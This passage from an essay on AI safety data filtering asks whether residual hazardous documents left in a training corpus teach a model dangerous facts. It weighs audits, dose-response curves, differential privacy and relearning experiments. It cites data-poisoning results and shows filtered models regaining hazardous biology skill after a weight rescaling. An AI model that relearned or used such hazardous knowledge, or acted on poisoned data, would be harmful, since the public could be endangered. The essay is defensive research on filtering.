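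Private training also makes a model worse at other tasks, because the noise obscures rare harmless facts along with rare dangerous ones. VaultGemma answered 11% of TriviaQA questions correctly, while Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without privacy, answered 40%.

Still, unlike any test, this method can cover facts that no examiner thought to ask about. If 4,000 residual documents each state a different fact once, the guarantee covers each fact separately. It doesn't cover what the documents have in common. The model could learn the vocabulary and general methods of virology from 4,000 papers while learning almost none of the facts that appear in only one of them.

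### Reading the residual documents

The number of residual documents may matter less than their content. If the filter missed only news stories about a disease outbreak, a model could memorize them all without learning how to grow the pathogen.

In the image experiment, the effect of unsafe pictures depended heavily on their content. Pictures of weapons were 37.5% of the unsafe pictures in the original corpus but accounted for only 0.8 points of the 4.1-point rise in unsafe outputs. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points, about three times as much per picture. A developer whose filter missed 10,000 pictures of weapons should therefore expect a smaller effect than one whose filter missed 10,000 nudes. Content also mattered in the protein study, where removing some virus families mainly affected predictions about those families.

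A developer who finds a residual document before training can delete it. Reading residual documents becomes useful when the model has already been trained, or when a sample has to represent documents that nobody has found. Suppose that 80,000 target documents remain among 400 million. To collect 300 of them at random, an auditor would have to search about 1.5 million documents, probably with a language model screening most of them. If experts read all 300 and find no working method, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of residual documents that contain one, so up to 800 such documents could still be in the corpus.

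This is good evidence that dangerous documents are rare among the residual ones, but poor evidence that there are none. It works better together with a list of facts, because the experts can then search the entire corpus for a particular quantity or reagent name without relying on a sample. A search can still miss a document that uses another name or unit, or describes a step without naming it.

Readers also judge documents one at a time, while a model learns from all of them. One paper might give a temperature and another the strain it applies to, and neither would look dangerous alone. Similarly, Friedrich and colleagues' image generator produced unsafe pictures even without unsafe training data. After testing several other explanations, they concluded that it probably combines elements from pictures that are each safe.

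### The case that no nonzero level is enough

A sceptic would first point out that the developer can't see how often a single fact recurs among documents that nobody has found. The safe level depends on that frequency, on the size of the model, and to some extent on the seed. The harm might also require only one fact. Most mistakes make the residual level look safer than it is, including an insensitive test, a careless audit, and an experiment on a model that is too small.

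Toxicologists accept this kind of argument for one class of substances, those that cause cancer by damaging DNA. According to More and colleagues, any exposure to these substances is widely assumed to be undesirable.

A model's weights can also contain information that never shows in its answers. Rosati and colleagues prove this with a model that has a single weight, which starts at zero. The model trains once on a secret answer, either +1 or −1, and then only on harmless examples whose answer is 0. Suppose each step moves the weight a tenth of the way towards the answer. After the secret example, the weight is +0.1 or −0.1. A hundred harmless examples then shrink it to about +0.000003 or −0.000003. The model's output is now practically zero, but the sign of the weight still reveals the secret answer.

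Slow relearning wouldn't convince the sceptic that a model is ignorant either. Rosati and colleagues trained the filtered and unfiltered models from O'Brien and colleagues on questions about hazardous biology. After 293 steps, the unfiltered model got 68.9% of its training questions right and the filtered one 58.5%. The researchers then multiplied one set of the filtered model's weights by eight and divided a matching set by eight. These changes cancel out, so the model gives the same answers as before, but after the same training it reached 69.3%. All three scores are averages of three runs that varied by a few points. At least in this short test, the filtered model's resistance to relearning seems to have depended on how its weights were scaled as well as on what it didn't know.

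The best reply to these arguments is that they apply just as well to a residual level of zero. No affordable audit can show that a corpus contains no target documents, and a model trained on none would still know something about the subject and could relearn quickly. Someone who rejects every nonzero level for these reasons must also reject claims that perfectly filtered models are ignorant.

The example with one weight also assumes that arithmetic is exact and that nothing else changes the weight. In a real model, billions of other tokens change the same weights, and rounding would wipe out many traces that small. The example is a good reason never to say that a model knows nothing, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a filtered model performs like a control.

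Regulators can't always remove cancer-causing substances from food. To help judge how serious the problem is, they calculate the margin of exposure, which is the ratio of the benchmark dose to the amount people consume. A developer could publish the equivalent ratio for residual documents without declaring any level safe.

### The case that some levels are enough

The strongest evidence that a nonzero residual level can support a claim of ignorance comes from facts that a model can learn only from the documents in question. Gu and colleagues' models could answer almost no questions about invented biographies below the threshold frequency. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 planted documents were too few to poison models of any size tested. For a fact that appears in only one training sequence, differentially private training provides something close to a proof that the model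 has not learned it.

A fact can appear in the training data rarely enough that the model doesn't learn it, as far as anyone can measure. If a developer knows how often each dangerous fact remains, and that frequency is well below the threshold at which a model of that size would learn it, the developer can reasonably say that the model lacks those facts. Removing every occurrence would mean discarding much more harmless text for little benefit.

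One objection is that the thresholds come from random facts about invented people. A model that has already learned most of virology may need fewer exposures to learn one more detail, or may be able to infer it. Another objection is that the thresholds fall as models grow.

A developer can answer the objection about model size by leaving a wide margin, for instance by checking that a small model still learns nothing from a dose far above the level the filter left. The objection about connected knowledge is harder to answer, because no published experiment has measured thresholds for dangerous facts in a model that already knows the surrounding science. Until someone does, the case for ignorance is strong for arbitrary details, such as a number that nobody could guess, and weaker for the ability to solve problems in the subject.

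### A worked claim

A complete argument has to connect a corpus audit to a dose-response curve and then to a margin. The image experiment is the most convenient example because it has a published formula, although it measures a behaviour rather than knowledge.

Suppose that a developer trains a similar image generator on eight million filtered pictures and wants to claim that the pictures its filter missed raise the share of unsafe outputs by less than one percentage point. An auditor checks 10,000 random pictures from the filtered corpus and finds none that are unsafe. By the rule of three, at most 0.03% of the corpus is unsafe, or 2,400 pictures. The published Hill curve turns this into a rise of

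10.6 × 0.03^1.16 ÷ (1.2^1.16 + 0.03^1.16) = 0.14 percentage points.

This is about a seventh of the margin. The developer could then claim that, on the prompts from the original experiment, models trained on this corpus produce on average less than one percentage point more unsafe pictures than models trained on no unsafe pictures.

The curve is the weakest part of the argument. The lowest nonzero dose in the experiment was 0.6%, 20 times the audit bound, so the predicted rise of 0.14 points is an extrapolation. At the audit bound, the square-root curve predicts a rise of 0.5 points, which is still within the margin, but the fourth-root curve predicts 1.6 points, which exceeds it.

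The developer could fix this by training models at a dose of 0.03%, but scores vary between seeds. At a dose of 0%, their standard deviation was two points. If they vary as much at 0.03%, the developer would need about 50 models at each dose for an 80% chance of showing that the true rise is below one point.

A larger audit would require fewer resources. Even on the fourth-root curve, the rise stays below one point if the dose is below about 0.0047%. To show that the dose is that low, the auditor would have to check 64,000 pictures and find nothing. More auditing can therefore make up for some ignorance about the curve, though an audit of any given size would be too small for some steeper curve.

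The auditor's definition of "unsafe" is another weak point. The doses on the curve are shares of pictures that one classifier flagged. If the developer filters with that classifier, an auditor who uses it again will find nothing. But in the original experiment, at least two of three other classifiers flagged 1.0% of the pictures that it had passed, so an auditor who applied the same two-of-three test would find about 100 unsafe pictures in a sample of 10,000. The developer could not compare that share directly with the doses on the curve, because the two are measured differently.

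The claim also covers only averages over many training runs, so any single model could be well above the average. A generator could satisfy the claim and still produce unsafe pictures for one test prompt in six, as the zero-dose control did.

For a language model, the step from the audit to the curve would be even weaker. An audit puts an upper bound on the number of target documents, but what the model learns depends on how often each fact appears. Removing near-copies before training would help with repeated pages, but not with a fact that hundreds of people have described in their own words.
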